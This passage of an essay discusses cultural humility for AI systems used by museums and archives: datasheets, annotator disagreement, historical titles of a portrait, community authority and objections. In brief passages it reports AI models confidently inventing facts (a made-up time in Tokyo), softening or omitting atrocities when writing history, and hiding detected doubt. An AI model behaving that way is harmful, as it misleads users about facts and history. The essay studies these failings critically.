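Foronda and colleagues' model case shows how humility differs from deference. A nurse phones a doctor about a patient and recommends a medication. The doctor is impatient and disagrees, but she remembers that the nurse spends more time with the patient and feels less able to speak up. She listens, explains why she is rejecting the recommendation, and later reflects on how she handled the call. This is a good example of the modest reading but a less convincing example of the full one, because the doctor keeps all the authority.

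Politeness is the easiest of these to confuse with humility in a chatbot. Baehr (2022) argues in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility* that some of the manners people associate with humility express other virtues. DeVilling describes a commercial model in 2024 that gave the exact time in Tokyo and, when the user questioned it, apologised and admitted it had no access to a clock. The model was just as polite when it made up the time. DeVilling attributes this behaviour to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer confident, complete answers to admissions of doubt.

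### Whether a machine can have it

The argument that machines cannot have humility starts from what humility is in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018) describes it as a way of relating to oneself and one's limitations, and discusses theories that root it in particular beliefs, emotions, desires or patterns of attention. Cultural humility adds a duty to examine one's background and prejudices. If an AI system has no self, it has nothing to examine, and its humble sentences only imitate humility.

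In the newspaper column *When humility becomes code*, the theologian Choi (2026) distinguishes situational humility, a behaviour such as saying "I may be wrong", from dispositional humility, a lasting way of being. Choi argues that developers can program the behaviour, but that the system "has no self to humble".

The column's example suggests the behaviour is worth having anyway. Researchers gave 1,000 clinical cases to two small, older OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini never asked for more context until the researchers made it assess its confidence and the gaps in its knowledge before answering. It then paused in 735 cases. With this step, both models scored about 12 percentage points lower on tests of communication quality, perhaps because confident-sounding answers score higher on those tests. A patient would still have reason to want the pauses, whatever was happening inside the model.

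One reply to the sceptics is that humility can be a property of behaviour. DeVilling treats virtues in machines as "functional dispositions in output", such as not asserting what the model cannot justify. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) proposes that medical AI should estimate its own uncertainty, recognise unfamiliar cases, accept correction and defer to people when the stakes are high. In its hypothetical example, a system warns a doctor that it was trained mostly on data from younger patients and may misjudge a 78-year-old's lungs. Such a warning is close to one of Tai's positionality statements.

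Researchers can also measure such behaviour. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) point out that humility, like fairness, cannot be observed directly, so they look for three things a humble agent would do. If a model has learned that 40 people died in the colonial revolt and then reads a petition that names 212 dead, it should notice the conflict, look for more evidence and, if it still cannot settle the number, tell the user. The researchers tested five combinations of model and agent software. Some of the more accurate ones noticed conflicts while working but then gave wrong answers without mentioning any doubt. An added instruction often made the systems admit doubt more frequently, but it also lowered their accuracy.

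It is difficult to tell humility from constant hedging, even with a careful measure. Sun and colleagues score how well a model detects conflicts with F1, which combines precision (the share of its warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of real conflicts it detects). If 50 of 100 questions contain a conflict, a model that gives a warning every time has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67. A model that detects 20 of the conflicts and gives no false warnings scores lower, at 0.57, so F1 may not penalise indiscriminate warnings enough.

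These studies concern intellectual humility, which is only part of cultural humility. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues explicitly exclude social humility, and a model could pass every test about conflicting death tolls without anyone consulting the descendants of those who died. *Humble Machines* (2022) comes closer to questions of power. It argues that those in power should care about the harm AI systems do when they treat trustworthy people as untrustworthy, and should consider that harm when choosing a system's input features, labels and decision thresholds. But people make those choices before the system classifies anyone.

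A second reply is that humility can belong to the institution that builds and corrects the system. Cultural humility is supposed to last a lifetime, but a released model usually stays the same until its developer updates it, so a user's correction in one conversation does not normally change what the next user reads. The developer can make corrections that carry over to later users, pay reviewers, and give a community a say in the model's design, none of which the model can do itself.

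Tervalon and Murray-García already applied their idea to institutions and thought researchers could assess it there through interviews, observation and feedback from communities. They asked, for example, whether a hospital that tells trainees not to use patients' children as interpreters provides anyone else to interpret. A hospital has no self in Choi's sense, so the original idea never depended entirely on having a self. Sceptics can answer that a hospital is made up of people who can examine themselves. An AI company is also made up of such people, and its staff are the obvious people to assess for whatever attitudes cultural humility requires.

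A system without a self can still have a standpoint. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that language models "are not culturally agnostic", though it studied only two models and two cultural dimensions. Yet according to Jones in *Culture Machines*, ChatGPT denies having a culture when asked. This may be fair if "culture" means personal experience, but a reader could easily take it to mean that ChatGPT's answers have no cultural slant. Developers therefore cannot rely on a model to describe its own standpoint and have to document it from outside.

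### Three things to check

A museum that wants to use AI can check for disclosure, revisability and shared authority without settling whether the system has a self. These three cover most of the criteria in the definitions of cultural humility.

Disclosure means readers can find out who or what produced a description, which sources it used and what those sources leave out. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that a system should make its limits visible when users are deciding whether to rely on it, so a notice on a separate policy page is probably not enough. A museum could test disclosure by showing visitors an answer, asking them where it came from, and comparing their replies with the developer's records.

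Revisability means that a justified correction changes what later users see and leaves a record of the change. Testers can submit one correction with good evidence and another with none. A system that accepts both is only deferring to the user. The name "Isabella" is a useful test case. A system that learned it from Lambrechts's article should be able to add the Rijksmuseum's later caution that the name may have been an alias.

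Shared authority means that the people described can make some decisions even when the staff disagree. The best evidence would be a case in which they overruled the staff. The Philadelphia group paid its reviewers, which is fair, but payment does not show that the reviewers could have overruled anyone.

The modest reading requires disclosure and revisability, and the full reading also requires shared authority. A model can do some of the disclosing, but a museum or developer has to arrange the rest through measures such as dated records and community review. The Rijksmuseum could meet the first two requirements fairly easily for Maris's portrait. To share authority, it would have to decide who can speak for the girl portrayed, whose relatives it probably cannot trace.

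## How cultural humility is built into labels, records and answers

A museum that wants disclosure, revisability and shared authority from an AI system has to build them in at each stage of development, starting with the choice of data.

### Writing down what the data are for

An archive usually has a mission statement and a collecting policy that limits what it will accept. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru recommend both to people who collect data about human culture for AI, and argue that this work should become its own specialism.

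One of their examples is WebText, the collection OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI gathered web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, if the link had earned at least three points from other users. This selection rule is hardly a policy, because it leaves Reddit's users to decide what is worth reading and does not specify whose history the pages should cover. A developer who had to write a mission statement first would at least have had to decide whether that was acceptable.

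Developers already have two forms for this kind of disclosure. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains, and a model card describes a trained model's intended uses and test results. Both are natural places for the admissions that Huang and Liem ask for. For the colonial archive, the key part of a datasheet might read:

> These 100 documents about the revolt all come from the colonial government's archive. Officials wrote 90 of them. The museum does not know how many petitions the government refused or destroyed. Two historians chose the labels, and no descendants of the petitioners have reviewed them. The museum will review the set again in 2028.

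The statement takes five minutes to write, but finding out what happened to the petitions could take weeks. The statement also doesn't change the data, so a model still learns from 90 official documents and 10 petitions. It mainly helps the next developer. Huang and Liem point out that researchers tend to reuse large datasets until the datasets look neutral, and someone who receives the 100 documents without the statement can't easily see what is missing.

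### Keeping annotators' disagreements

Developers usually ask several annotators to label each item and then keep only the majority's answer. The Dutch dataset ConConCor gives some idea of what this discards. In *Capturing Contentiousness*, Brate, Nesterov and colleagues (2021) took 2,715 snippets from newspapers published between 1890 and 1941. Nearly all contained a word that might offend people today, and annotators judged whether the word was contentious in that context. Most snippets received at least seven answers. The annotators were 416 paid crowd workers, who labelled 50 snippets each, and a small group of humanities scholars.

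They often disagreed. The median Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement that Forum AI also used, was 0.39 among answers that took a side. The scholars agreed with each other more, with alphas of 0.46, 0.50 and 0.65 on their three batches.

Excluding test questions, 2,520 snippets had answers from more than one crowd worker. More than 80% of the annotators agreed on 1,047 of these, and at most 80% agreed on the other 1,473. If each of those 1,473 snippets had seven annotators, at most five agreed, so keeping only the most common label would discard at least two answers per snippet, or at least 2,946 of the 10,311 answers (29%). Some of the discarded answers may have been "I don't know" or reports that the old print was illegible, but a developer who keeps only the most common label cannot tell.

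A four-to-three vote also produces the same label as a seven-to-none vote. If the developer stores the vote shares instead (57% and 100%), a catalogue tool could ask a curator about the first case and add a warning automatically in the second.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that majority voting can also suppress the people who know most about a question. If two of the seven annotators belong to the group a word describes and find it insulting, while the other five see nothing wrong, the vote labels the word harmless. Collecting more snippets from the same mix of people would repeat the result. Averaging the ratings reduces the problem but can still produce a score that nobody gave. If five people rate the word 2 out of 10 for offensiveness and two rate it 9, the average is 4.

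Fazelpour and Fleisher think some disagreements do not deserve to be kept, and they distinguish belonging to a marginalised group from having knowledge that bears on the task. A developer therefore needs to know something about who the annotators were and, ideally, why they answered as they did. ConConCor is little help with this because the scholars took part anonymously and the public dataset leaves out the crowd workers' demographic details.

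To remove unreliable annotators, Brate and colleagues tried dropping the 83 crowd workers who agreed least with the others, which raised the median alpha from 0.39 to 0.50. But removing people who disagree nearly always raises agreement, so this does not show that the 83 were careless. Dropping the 30 people who missed at least three of five test questions raised the median only to 0.41. Even the test questions were doubtful, since only 40% and 56% of the crowd agreed on two that the scholars had answered unanimously. Brate and colleagues sensibly kept everyone in the rest of their analysis.

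### Replacing a term without losing it

After the dispute over Maris's portrait, the Rijksmuseum set up a team from several departments to review its language. The museum now writes "enslaved" instead of "slaves", and avoids "exotic" for things that merely differ from a European norm. The Dutch National Museum of World Cultures published a guide called *Words Matter*, which lists contested terms, explains their history and the objections to them, and suggests alternatives. The word "unfinished" in its subtitle fairly describes any such list.

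Both museums changed how they write today while acknowledging the old words. Tai helped plan a similar project at the library of the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2019. A graduate student checked the descriptions of collections on the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans against a handbook by the Japanese American Citizens League. Using the handbook spared the library the long work of agreeing on terms with the community, though the staff accepted that one list might not suit everyone. According to Tai, they also planned to keep the earlier versions on GitHub, a site that records each change to a file, and to publish notes explaining the revisions.

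A good revision can add information to a description. In its guide to "conscious editing", Wilson Special Collections Library (2022) at the University of North Carolina prints old and new descriptions side by side. One old description said that a man had run "an Indian school in Arizona". The new one names the San Carlos Boarding School, identifies its pupils as Apache, and keeps "Indian school" in quotation marks as the term people used at the time. The editors also dated one of their own judgements, writing that the school's approach "in 2020 is viewed as paternalistic", so that later editors can check whether people still see it that way.

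Another old entry, headed "Cherokee Nation Migration", now refers to forced removal and the Trail of Tears, a search term the old version lacked. The new entry is clearly more accurate but, as the guide prints it, no longer mentions a claim by a firm called Bryan & Co. over contracts to feed the Cherokee. A historian of the contractors would find the old description more useful, which is a practical reason to keep both.

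Grammar can also hide who did something. *Anti-Racist Description Resources* (2019), by Archives for Black Lives in Philadelphia, asks archivists to avoid the passive voice when they describe oppression. In its example, the 1970 shooting at Kent State University, an archivist can write that four students "were killed" during "a clash", or that members of the Ohio National Guard killed them. The group presents this as part of unlearning the "neutral" voice, but a defender of neutrality could also accept the second version, because nobody disputes who fired.

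The Philadelphia group also revised its own work publicly. Its resources had recommended the book *White Fragility*. After several Black activists criticised the book, the group kept it on the list but added a note saying that the group no longer recommended it.

### Deleting data instead

AI developers have mostly responded to offensive labels by removing them. ImageNet's developers removed its offensive categories for people. Tiny Images, a set of about 80 million very small pictures, went offline altogether after the researchers Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu audited it.

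Deleting a slur from a dataset's labels prevents a harm that a catalogue note would not. A museum visitor can read an old title together with the explanation beside it, but a conventional image classifier learns only to connect pictures with labels. If a label is a slur, the model may apply it to a photograph of a stranger, even if the documentation explains the word carefully. Huang and Liem's comparison between museums and datasets is therefore less exact than it looks. Keeping old wording and explaining it suits text that people read, but it would be a bad rule for the labels that a classifier can produce.

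Huang and Liem point out that deletion removes the connection between the data and models that developers had already trained on them. If one of those models still produces an insulting label, outsiders can no longer check whether the label came from Tiny Images. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. It might be better to stop distributing the data, publish a list of their problems, and let auditors see a restricted copy. That would still mean storing photographs of people who never agreed to be in the set, so full deletion may be right for some pictures.

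### Searching millions of records

The National Library of the Netherlands has more than 120 million digitised pages, far too many for people to check by hand. A list of bad words is the simplest tool, but ConConCor shows that it is not enough, because the same word can be contentious in one context and harmless in another. Of the 91 words it covers, the majority of annotators found six contentious in every snippet, eleven in none, and 52 in some snippets but not others. They judged "barbarians" contentious in seven snippets, including one that used the word for people who were not Chinese, and harmless in 15, including a socialist promise to fight with propaganda and not with "the barbarians' weapons".

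Brate and colleagues also tested a simple classifier that used only the word, not the sentence around it. It found about 77% of the words that a given annotator usually judged contentious, and about 77% of its warnings were right. A baseline that used only how often each annotator called anything contentious found 12% to 13%. The classifier's figures are not quite consistent. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on contentious and harmless words, was also about 77%, so its overall accuracy should be about the same, but the paper reports 69% to 72%. It seems safest to conclude that the word alone helps somewhat to predict an annotator's judgment, and to ignore the exact scores.

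DE-BIAS, a European project that involved Europeana, produced a more practical tool, described in *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (2025). The tool looks for terms from a multilingual vocabulary drawn up with the communities concerned, and uses language models to help judge the context. When it finds an offensive term, it leaves the word in place and adds an explanation of its history. It has processed more than 7.9 million records. The published tests measure precision but not recall, so they don't show how many offensive terms the tool misses.

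Even a good tool can produce many false warnings at this scale. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 records use an offensive term, and that a tool finds 1,800 of them but also flags 2% of the other 98,000. It produces 1,960 false warnings, slightly more than the number of correct ones. If about half the warnings are wrong, curators may soon stop reading them.

Word-based tools also miss some problems. A tool that looks for slurs would pass "Cherokee Nation Migration", which contains none, and would not detect that an old description left the Apache out. Analysing pictures as well as text, as Oddi, Romagna and colleagues do in *Bias Detection in Cultural Heritage Metadata*, could in principle reveal such gaps. But their pilot uses only 50 image-text pairs from the Italian culture ministry's catalogue, too few to estimate an error rate for a national catalogue.

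### Letting a language model rewrite descriptions

A language model can read a whole description and propose a new one, so it might catch a euphemism such as "migration" that a word list misses, but it might also introduce a new one. The closest evidence is *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), which tested models writing about the past from scratch. The test covered 500 contested events from 45 countries, each with a factual and a revisionist account for comparison, and 11 kinds of task. Under neutral prompts, the rate of revisionist answers ranged from 10.6% to 31.6%, and it was higher in short or rhetorical formats, including museum labels. The models usually erred by softening or omitting the worst facts in smooth, confident prose, and rarely invented anything.

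The same models did far worse when instructed to write a revisionist account, with rates of 80.7% to 96.9%. This matters more for a public chatbot than for a museum, which has no reason to give such an instruction.

A check on writing quality would not catch a softened label. Before studying what models wrote about museum objects, Jiang and colleagues screened descriptions from 15 models for grammar, coherence and completeness. They kept the five models whose descriptions passed for more than 90% of 750 objects. They deliberately did not check factual or cultural correctness, so a fluent label that left out a massacre would have passed.

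Rewriting a record could be safer than writing one from scratch, because the model works from the old record. A museum could test this by giving a model the old Cherokee entry from the North Carolina guide. It could then check whether the model changes "migration" to forced removal, as the human revision did, and whether it keeps Bryan & Co., which the human revision dropped. Until such tests have been run on a good number of records, a curator should approve each change and the museum should keep the original.

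### A record with every title

Parallel descriptions are several names or accounts of one item that a museum keeps side by side, each with its source and date. Huang and Liem recommend them, but warn that turning them all into equal tags is too simple. If "Isabella" and "Little Negress" are both just tags on Maris's portrait, the data gives a program no basis for choosing between them.

The record therefore needs to mark the status of each title in a form that software can use. *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used* (2023) distinguishes two ways databases do this. WordNet, a dictionary for computers, includes the phrase "offensive term" in a definition, so a program has to search the text to find the warning. Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, connects its entry for "redneck" to its entry for "pejorative", so a program can follow the link.

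A record for the portrait could look like this, with the newest title first:

| Title | Source | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella | Rijksmuseum, from the Maris family papers | 2020 | Preferred; may be an alias |
| Young Woman with a Fan | Rijksmuseum, after a public debate | 2015 | Superseded; wrong about the sitter's age |
| Little Negress | Rijksmuseum curator | 1970s | Superseded; offensive |
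| East Indian type; Oriental girl sitting in an armchair | Rijksmuseum, on acquisition | 1922 | Superseded; stereotype |
| Portrait | Stedelijk Museum | 1916 | Superseded; uncontested |
| Little Negress | Newspaper review | 1908 | Offensive; may refer to another version |
| Isabella (negress) | Maris, in a letter | 1907 | Evidence for the name; second word offensive; refers to a sketch |

The record should have three more fields. One would list what is missing, including the sitter's surname and any account by the sitter herself. The others would give the date of the last review and an address for corrections.

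A search engine should index all seven titles, so that a historian with a catalogue from the 1970s can still find the painting. It should show "Isabella" as the result's heading whichever title the person typed, and keep the offensive titles out of its autocomplete suggestions. It should also score the painting only on its best-matching title. If the engine adds up the matches instead, three of the seven titles will count towards a search for the racist word, and the portrait will rank above other pictures only because its history is well documented.

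A chatbot needs a different rule because it writes sentences. If a user asks for the title, it could reply that the painting is *Isabella*, that the name comes from the artist's papers and may be an alias, and that the museum has used other titles. It doesn't need to quote those titles, because someone who only wants a caption doesn't need to read an insult. If the user asks why the museum changed the title, the chatbot should quote the old titles and say who used them and when, because the explanation makes little sense without them.

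Each row in the table has its own status because chatbots often retrieve a few lines of a database instead of the whole record. If the museum put a single warning at the top of the record, a chatbot could retrieve the 1970s title without the warning and present it as fact. Developers who use the record to train an image classifier should take only the preferred title, or no title, for the same reason that ImageNet's offensive categories had to be removed.

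### Giving communities a decision

Staff can do all of this on their own, so it satisfies only the modest reading of cultural humility. The full reading also concerns who controls the record.

The best-known guidelines for Indigenous material are the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles complement the earlier FAIR principles, which ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR data are easy for anyone to use, including AI developers. CARE adds that the people the data are about should benefit from that use and have a say in it.

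Traditional Knowledge labels are one way to build cultural humility into the record itself. The organisation Local Contexts provides the labels, and a community can adapt them in its own words. The community can use a label to say how it should be credited, ask people not to use a recording commercially, or explain that a song belongs to a particular season. The community decides which labels apply, and the museum displays them.

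The labels inform people but do not stop anyone from using an item. They are not licences, and a program that collects a photograph for training can easily copy it without its label. A developer who wants to respect the labels has to store each one with its item and write a rule for it, such as leaving seasonal songs out of the training data. Access controls are firmer, as in Mukurtu, a system discussed by Jo and Gebru that grew out of work with the Warumungu community in Australia. It lets communities set who can see each item according to their own protocols, but this works only while the item stays inside the system. Once a model has learned from a recording, changing who can open the file does not remove what the model learned.

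Museums have also let local people decide what to collect. Birmingham Museums Trust began a three-year project called Collecting Birmingham in 2015. The Trust spent much of the first year talking to focus groups about life in the city, then realised that most participants were already involved in heritage. In the second year, staff went to local venues and events, and people proposed more contentious objects, including some related to race or religion. An AI developer who posts an open invitation to "the community" should expect the same problem the Trust had in its first year.

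In Rotterdam, the project that began with the Bulgarian's minivan chose 30 items and then asked residents for more. It received so many proposals that the museum recruited residents to a committee, which has set the criteria and met regularly to apply them since 2017. The collection has reached 100 items, including the mayor, a summer carnival and a church that shelters people in need. A museum can't store items like these, so the committee decides what deserves a description. This makes it a good model for a dataset. Residents could decide which events a local history chatbot should cover before anyone gathers documents, instead of labelling documents a developer has already picked.

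Huang and Liem report no case in which the residents of either city overruled the staff, and a committee without that power may be only a token. They suggest that developers learn from citizen science, in which participants help shape the research from start to finish.

Shared authority also costs money. Split equally, the fund raised by Archives for Black Lives in Philadelphia would have paid its nine reviewers about $110 each. That is a token payment for expert comments on a long document, although the group was a loose association that relied on 28 donors. A museum or an AI company could afford much more. The group also warns against relying on one person to represent a community and suggests a community review process, which would cost more.

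### What a chatbot should tell its user

By the time a user asks what caused the colonial revolt, the datasheet and the record should already contain what the chatbot needs to say about its sources. A good short answer might be:

> Most of the 100 surviving documents blame outside agitators, but colonial officials wrote 90 of them. The other ten are petitions, which blame a new tax. The archive holds nothing by anyone else.

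The last sentence is useful because it is specific. A line such as "some perspectives may be missing" would fit any answer, so users would quickly learn to skip it. The chatbot should mention a missing perspective only when it could plausibly change the answer. If a user asks which month the revolt began, the date and its source are enough.

Very short answers are harder to get right. Museum labels were among the formats in which models softened history most, presumably because a short text has to leave something out and the worst facts are awkward to state. A developer could tell the model to keep who did what to whom and cut background first.

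Users also need a way to correct the record. If someone tells a chatbot that the girl in Maris's portrait had a particular surname, the chatbot should say that the museum has found no surname, ask for evidence, and pass the claim and the evidence to a named member of staff. If the evidence is good, the museum adds a dated row to the record, and the next user gets the new answer. Otherwise, the museum should still reply and keep a note of the claim, since other evidence may turn up.

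The effect of such disclosures on people reading answers about culture and history seems largely untested. They may not help much, because false balance still misled people in Koehler's experiment when they saw exact counts of expert opinion. A sentence about the 90 official documents may do just as little if the rest of the answer follows the officials' version. A museum could test this by showing one group of visitors the answer with the sentences about authorship and missing accounts, and another group the answer without them. It would then ask both groups who wrote most of the documents and how sure they are about the cause of the revolt. The sentences would be worth keeping if the first group knew more about the documents and were less sure of the cause, but no less sure of undisputed facts such as the date.

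## Objections to cultural humility, and the replies

Museums have hardly begun to test whether admitting a standpoint helps their visitors. Doctors and therapists have practised cultural humility for longer, but critics in health care say the evidence that it helps is thin.

### Vagueness and thin evidence

Applied to AI, their complaint looks like this:

1. A goal is worth adopting only if people can tell when they have met it, and if meeting it does some good.
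2. Nobody has said clearly what a culturally humble professional does differently.
3. Nobody has shown that patients benefit.
4. Developers therefore have little reason to adopt cultural humility.

The second premise has some support. Bauer, Balaraman and Gilmore (2025), in *Mental Health Providers’ Attitudes, Norms, and Beliefs About Cultural Humility*, report the complaint that the application of cultural humility "can be vague". Ten of the 16 American mental health workers they interviewed were keen to practise it but less confident that they could. Chowdhury, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *When in Rome…*, cite several scholars who think cultural humility lacks a concrete definition.

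In *Becoming the student of the patient*, Corrigan and Kearney (2026), who themselves teach cultural humility to medical students in Belfast, report the criticism that there is no good evidence of its effect on patients. Supporters do not always look for such evidence. In *Cultural Humility Training in Mental Health Service Provision*, Konidaris and Petrakis (2025) reviewed 56 publications and supported the training, but did not set out to test whether it works.

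Psychotherapy has better data. *The effects of cultural humility on therapeutic alliance and psychotherapy outcomes* (2024) combined 13 studies. Therapists' cultural humility correlated at 0.66 with the quality of the working relationship and at 0.39 with the results of therapy, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.39 means that humility and results share about 15% of their variation. Scott (2022), in *The Association of Psychotherapist Cultural Humility and Client Experiences*, also found a correlation of 0.39 in eight studies of how clients saw their therapists.

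These figures do not show that humility causes the improvement. A client who likes her therapist may call him humble and also report feeling better. Research on the related idea of cultural competence gives some reason to suspect this. In *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015), clients' ratings of their therapists' competence correlated at 0.75 with measures of how the therapy was going, such as satisfaction, but only at 0.29 with outcomes.

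Two studies that followed clients over time are less encouraging. Pace (2018), in *A longitudinal assessment of therapist multicultural competence process and outcome*, found almost no link between competence ratings and results among 1,458 clients of 35 therapists. Differences between therapists explained little of the variation in ratings. This matters because ratings can predict improvement without identifying better therapists. If two therapists each have one client who rates them 5 and improves by 10 points, and another who rates them 3 and improves by 4, the ratings predict improvement perfectly, but swapping the therapists would change nothing. *Cultural Humility and Outcome Rating Scale* (2023) found that clients' scores tended to be poorer in sessions where they thought their therapist was humbler than usual. This may be because therapists bring up culture when a client is already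 struggling, but that is a guess.

So the third premise is too strong for therapy, though probably fair for medicine in general. Hardly any of this applies to AI. A chatbot that explains a colonial revolt is not treating anyone's symptoms, and a warm relationship with its user could do harm if the answer is wrong.

Research on therapists' cultural competence offers a lesson about measurement that also applies to AI. *Cultural Adaptations and Therapist Multicultural Competence* (Smith, Soto and colleagues, 2018) found that clients' ratings of their therapists' competence correlated with treatment results at 0.38, while therapists' ratings of themselves correlated at only 0.06. Developers who want to know how humble their system is should therefore ask the people it describes, not their own staff or the model. Smith and colleagues also found that adapting treatment to clients' cultures had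 a moderate benefit across 99 studies. That is an argument for changing the product instead of the attitude, and since adaptation requires knowing something about the culture, it supports competence at least as much as humility.

The vagueness of cultural humility is easier to fix than the lack of evidence for it. Bauer and colleagues suggest counting behaviour, such as how often a therapist asks for feedback, and a museum can count the corrections it receives and acts on. The lack of evidence is a good reason to run trials before spending much money. It is not a reason to prefer neutrality, because paired-prompt tests of neutrality measure whether answers are even-handed, not whether readers end up better informed.

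### Who speaks for a community

Sharing authority creates a problem that admitting a standpoint does not:

1. A museum cannot negotiate with a whole community, so it has to deal with a few people who speak for it.
2. Members of a community disagree with one another.
3. The choice of spokespeople therefore often decides the answer.
4. Whoever makes that choice, whether a museum or a government, keeps the power that the museum meant to share.

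Suppose 60% of the petitioners' descendants want to call the revolt a war of independence, and the other 40% reject the name because their ancestors wanted lower taxes, not a new state. If the museum picks one descendant at random, it has a 40% chance of getting the minority view. If it picks nine at random and they vote, the minority view still wins about 27% of the time. Real committees are less representative than random ones, because volunteers tend to have spare time and strong opinions.

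Broad labels make disagreement within a group easy to miss. Chowdhury and colleagues thought the label "South Asian" hid too much, so they recruited the 28 older adults they interviewed in Ontario by language. The participants came from four countries. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, object to AI research that treats "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" as if each had one stable set of preferences. They would give more say to the people most exposed to harm from AI, whatever their group. That could work well for a tool that misidentifies faces, but it helps less in deciding what to call a revolt.

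A national government is a convenient partner because its ministry of culture is easy to contact. But if the rebels came from a region that now wants autonomy, the ministry may prefer a story about national unity. A government can still be the right partner. For example, the US rules on human remains let Indian Tribes, which have their own governments, give or refuse consent.

A museum can answer much of this objection by sharing authority with a community without appointing one spokesperson. It can keep both names for the revolt side by side, and ask for a single decision only when it needs one, such as whether to display a sacred object. If the community is split on that, the museum should probably keep the object in storage for now, because it can display the object later but cannot undo a display. Withholding by default would be dangerous for accounts of public events, since any faction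 could then suppress an account of a massacre by objecting to it.

Under cultural humility, somebody still has to decide who counts as a descendant. Neutrality has a similar problem, because maximum equal approval also needs someone to define the groups. A mistake in defining those groups distorts a measurement, but a mistake about who counts as a descendant can give the wrong people a veto.

### Treating people as types

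Tervalon and Murray-García proposed humility partly because of a nurse who "knew" how Hispanic patients express pain. Critics think that attention to culture brings her mistake back:

1. A system that adjusts to a person's culture first has to decide which culture that is.
2. What it has learned about the culture is at best an average.
3. Many people differ from the average of their group.
4. The system will therefore treat some people as types.

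In *Cultural awareness workshops*, Shepherd (2019) draws on his years of running such training to argue that it "almost has to be essentialized to justify its existence", because without clear differences between cultures there would be little to teach. Yet some people follow only parts of their culture, and others belong to several. The therapists in Bauer and colleagues' study worried about making a client feel like a "spokesperson" for a group, though they described this as a risk, not something they had seen.

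*Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) provides a little evidence on models that imitate national cultures. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer 72 two-option survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would, then compared its answers with those of real respondents. Its similarity score for China was 0.60 when it simply picked an option and 0.68 when it reasoned first. When it wrote editorials, radio interviews and similar texts, 40% of its answers for China fitted neither option. The "Chinese" view therefore depended partly on how the researchers asked, although the confidence intervals for the scores overlap.

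The study did not measure stereotyping, and scores like these cannot rule it out. Suppose 60% of a country's people answer yes to a question and a model playing someone from that country always answers yes. If the score is one minus the gap between the two shares of yes answers, the model gets 0.60, even though it never gives the answer that the other 40% gave. A model that says yes 60% of the time gets a perfect score, but if it guesses individual people's answers that way, it is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

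This is a strong case against tailoring answers to a user's presumed culture, but tailoring is not cultural humility. The 1998 definition asks doctors to assess each patient afresh. Even Shepherd, who wants to retire the workshops, sees merit in one part of the humility approach, letting the patient decide how much culture has to do with the problem. A chatbot could leave that decision to the user by never guessing their culture from a name or a language, and by giving everyone the same account of the revolt unless they ask for a different one.

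The objection is stronger when a museum uses ethnicity to decide who gets a say. The museum can reduce the problem by asking for a specific connection, such as a great-grandparent who signed one of the petitions.

### Room for false accounts

If every description comes from a standpoint, it can seem that no description is simply wrong:

1. A culturally humble system stays open to every group's account of the past.
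2. A system that is open to every account has no grounds for rejecting any of them.
3. Some accounts are false, such as Holocaust denial.
4. A humble system therefore has to make room for falsehoods.

The second premise confuses openness about names and significance with openness about facts. People often know best what to call themselves and what an event means to them, so a system can reasonably defer to them on both, but factual claims need evidence. If burial registers confirm 190 of the 212 deaths named in the petition, the officials' figure of 40 is wrong, whoever believes it. Historians can still argue about the other 22 names and about how much the revolt mattered. "Massacre" is a harder case because the word is partly a name and partly a factual claim, and the factual part still needs evidence.

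Archivists have tried to make a similar distinction between neutrality and objectivity. Off the Record's *Community Is Not Neutral* (2022), a post on an archivists' blog, imagines a university archive that wants to document campus life from all perspectives and so collects the records of student groups before those of the administration. The post says this choice is not neutral but is objective, because it follows from the archive's stated goal. This test seems too weak, since an archive whose goal was to flatter the administration could also pass it. The historian Thomas Haskell offered a better test when he argued that political commitment never gives scholars "the privilege of lying or obscuring the truth for good causes".

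The archivist Mark Greene, who discusses Haskell's view in *A Critique of Social Justice as an Archival Imperative* (2013), thinks objectivity is impossible. He asks how equally logical and honest historians could otherwise reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. He would prefer archivists to explain their choices openly. But such disagreements show only that evidence leaves some questions open, and no careful historian could conclude from those burial registers that 40 people died.

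Humility about evidence is still useful. A model may give official reports more weight than oral testimony because of its training, and descendants can point this out. If the testimony is good, for instance because three families independently name the same victims, the developer should change the model's answer.

The full reading of cultural humility needs an explicit limit on what a community can decide. A community can reasonably decide whether the museum shows an object, and it can publish its own account under its own name. But the objection would succeed if the community could also make the museum's chatbot state a death toll that the registers contradict.

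### A political programme

Many people who would accept all of this still object to the politics of the full reading:

1. The full reading requires developers to correct imbalances of power.
2. To do that, they need a view of who has power and who ought to have it.
3. Many users reject any particular view on this.
4. A general-purpose system that follows the full reading therefore takes a political side against many of its users.

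Greene makes this case most carefully in his article, though he objects to social justice as a duty for archivists, not to cultural humility by name. He calls himself an activist archivist and wants collections to represent everyone, but he believes archives need to be neutral ground. He cites a project on school desegregation in Virginia, in which speaking out against racism made segregationists less likely to let volunteers survey or collect their records. Losing those records would leave an archive with less evidence about segregation.

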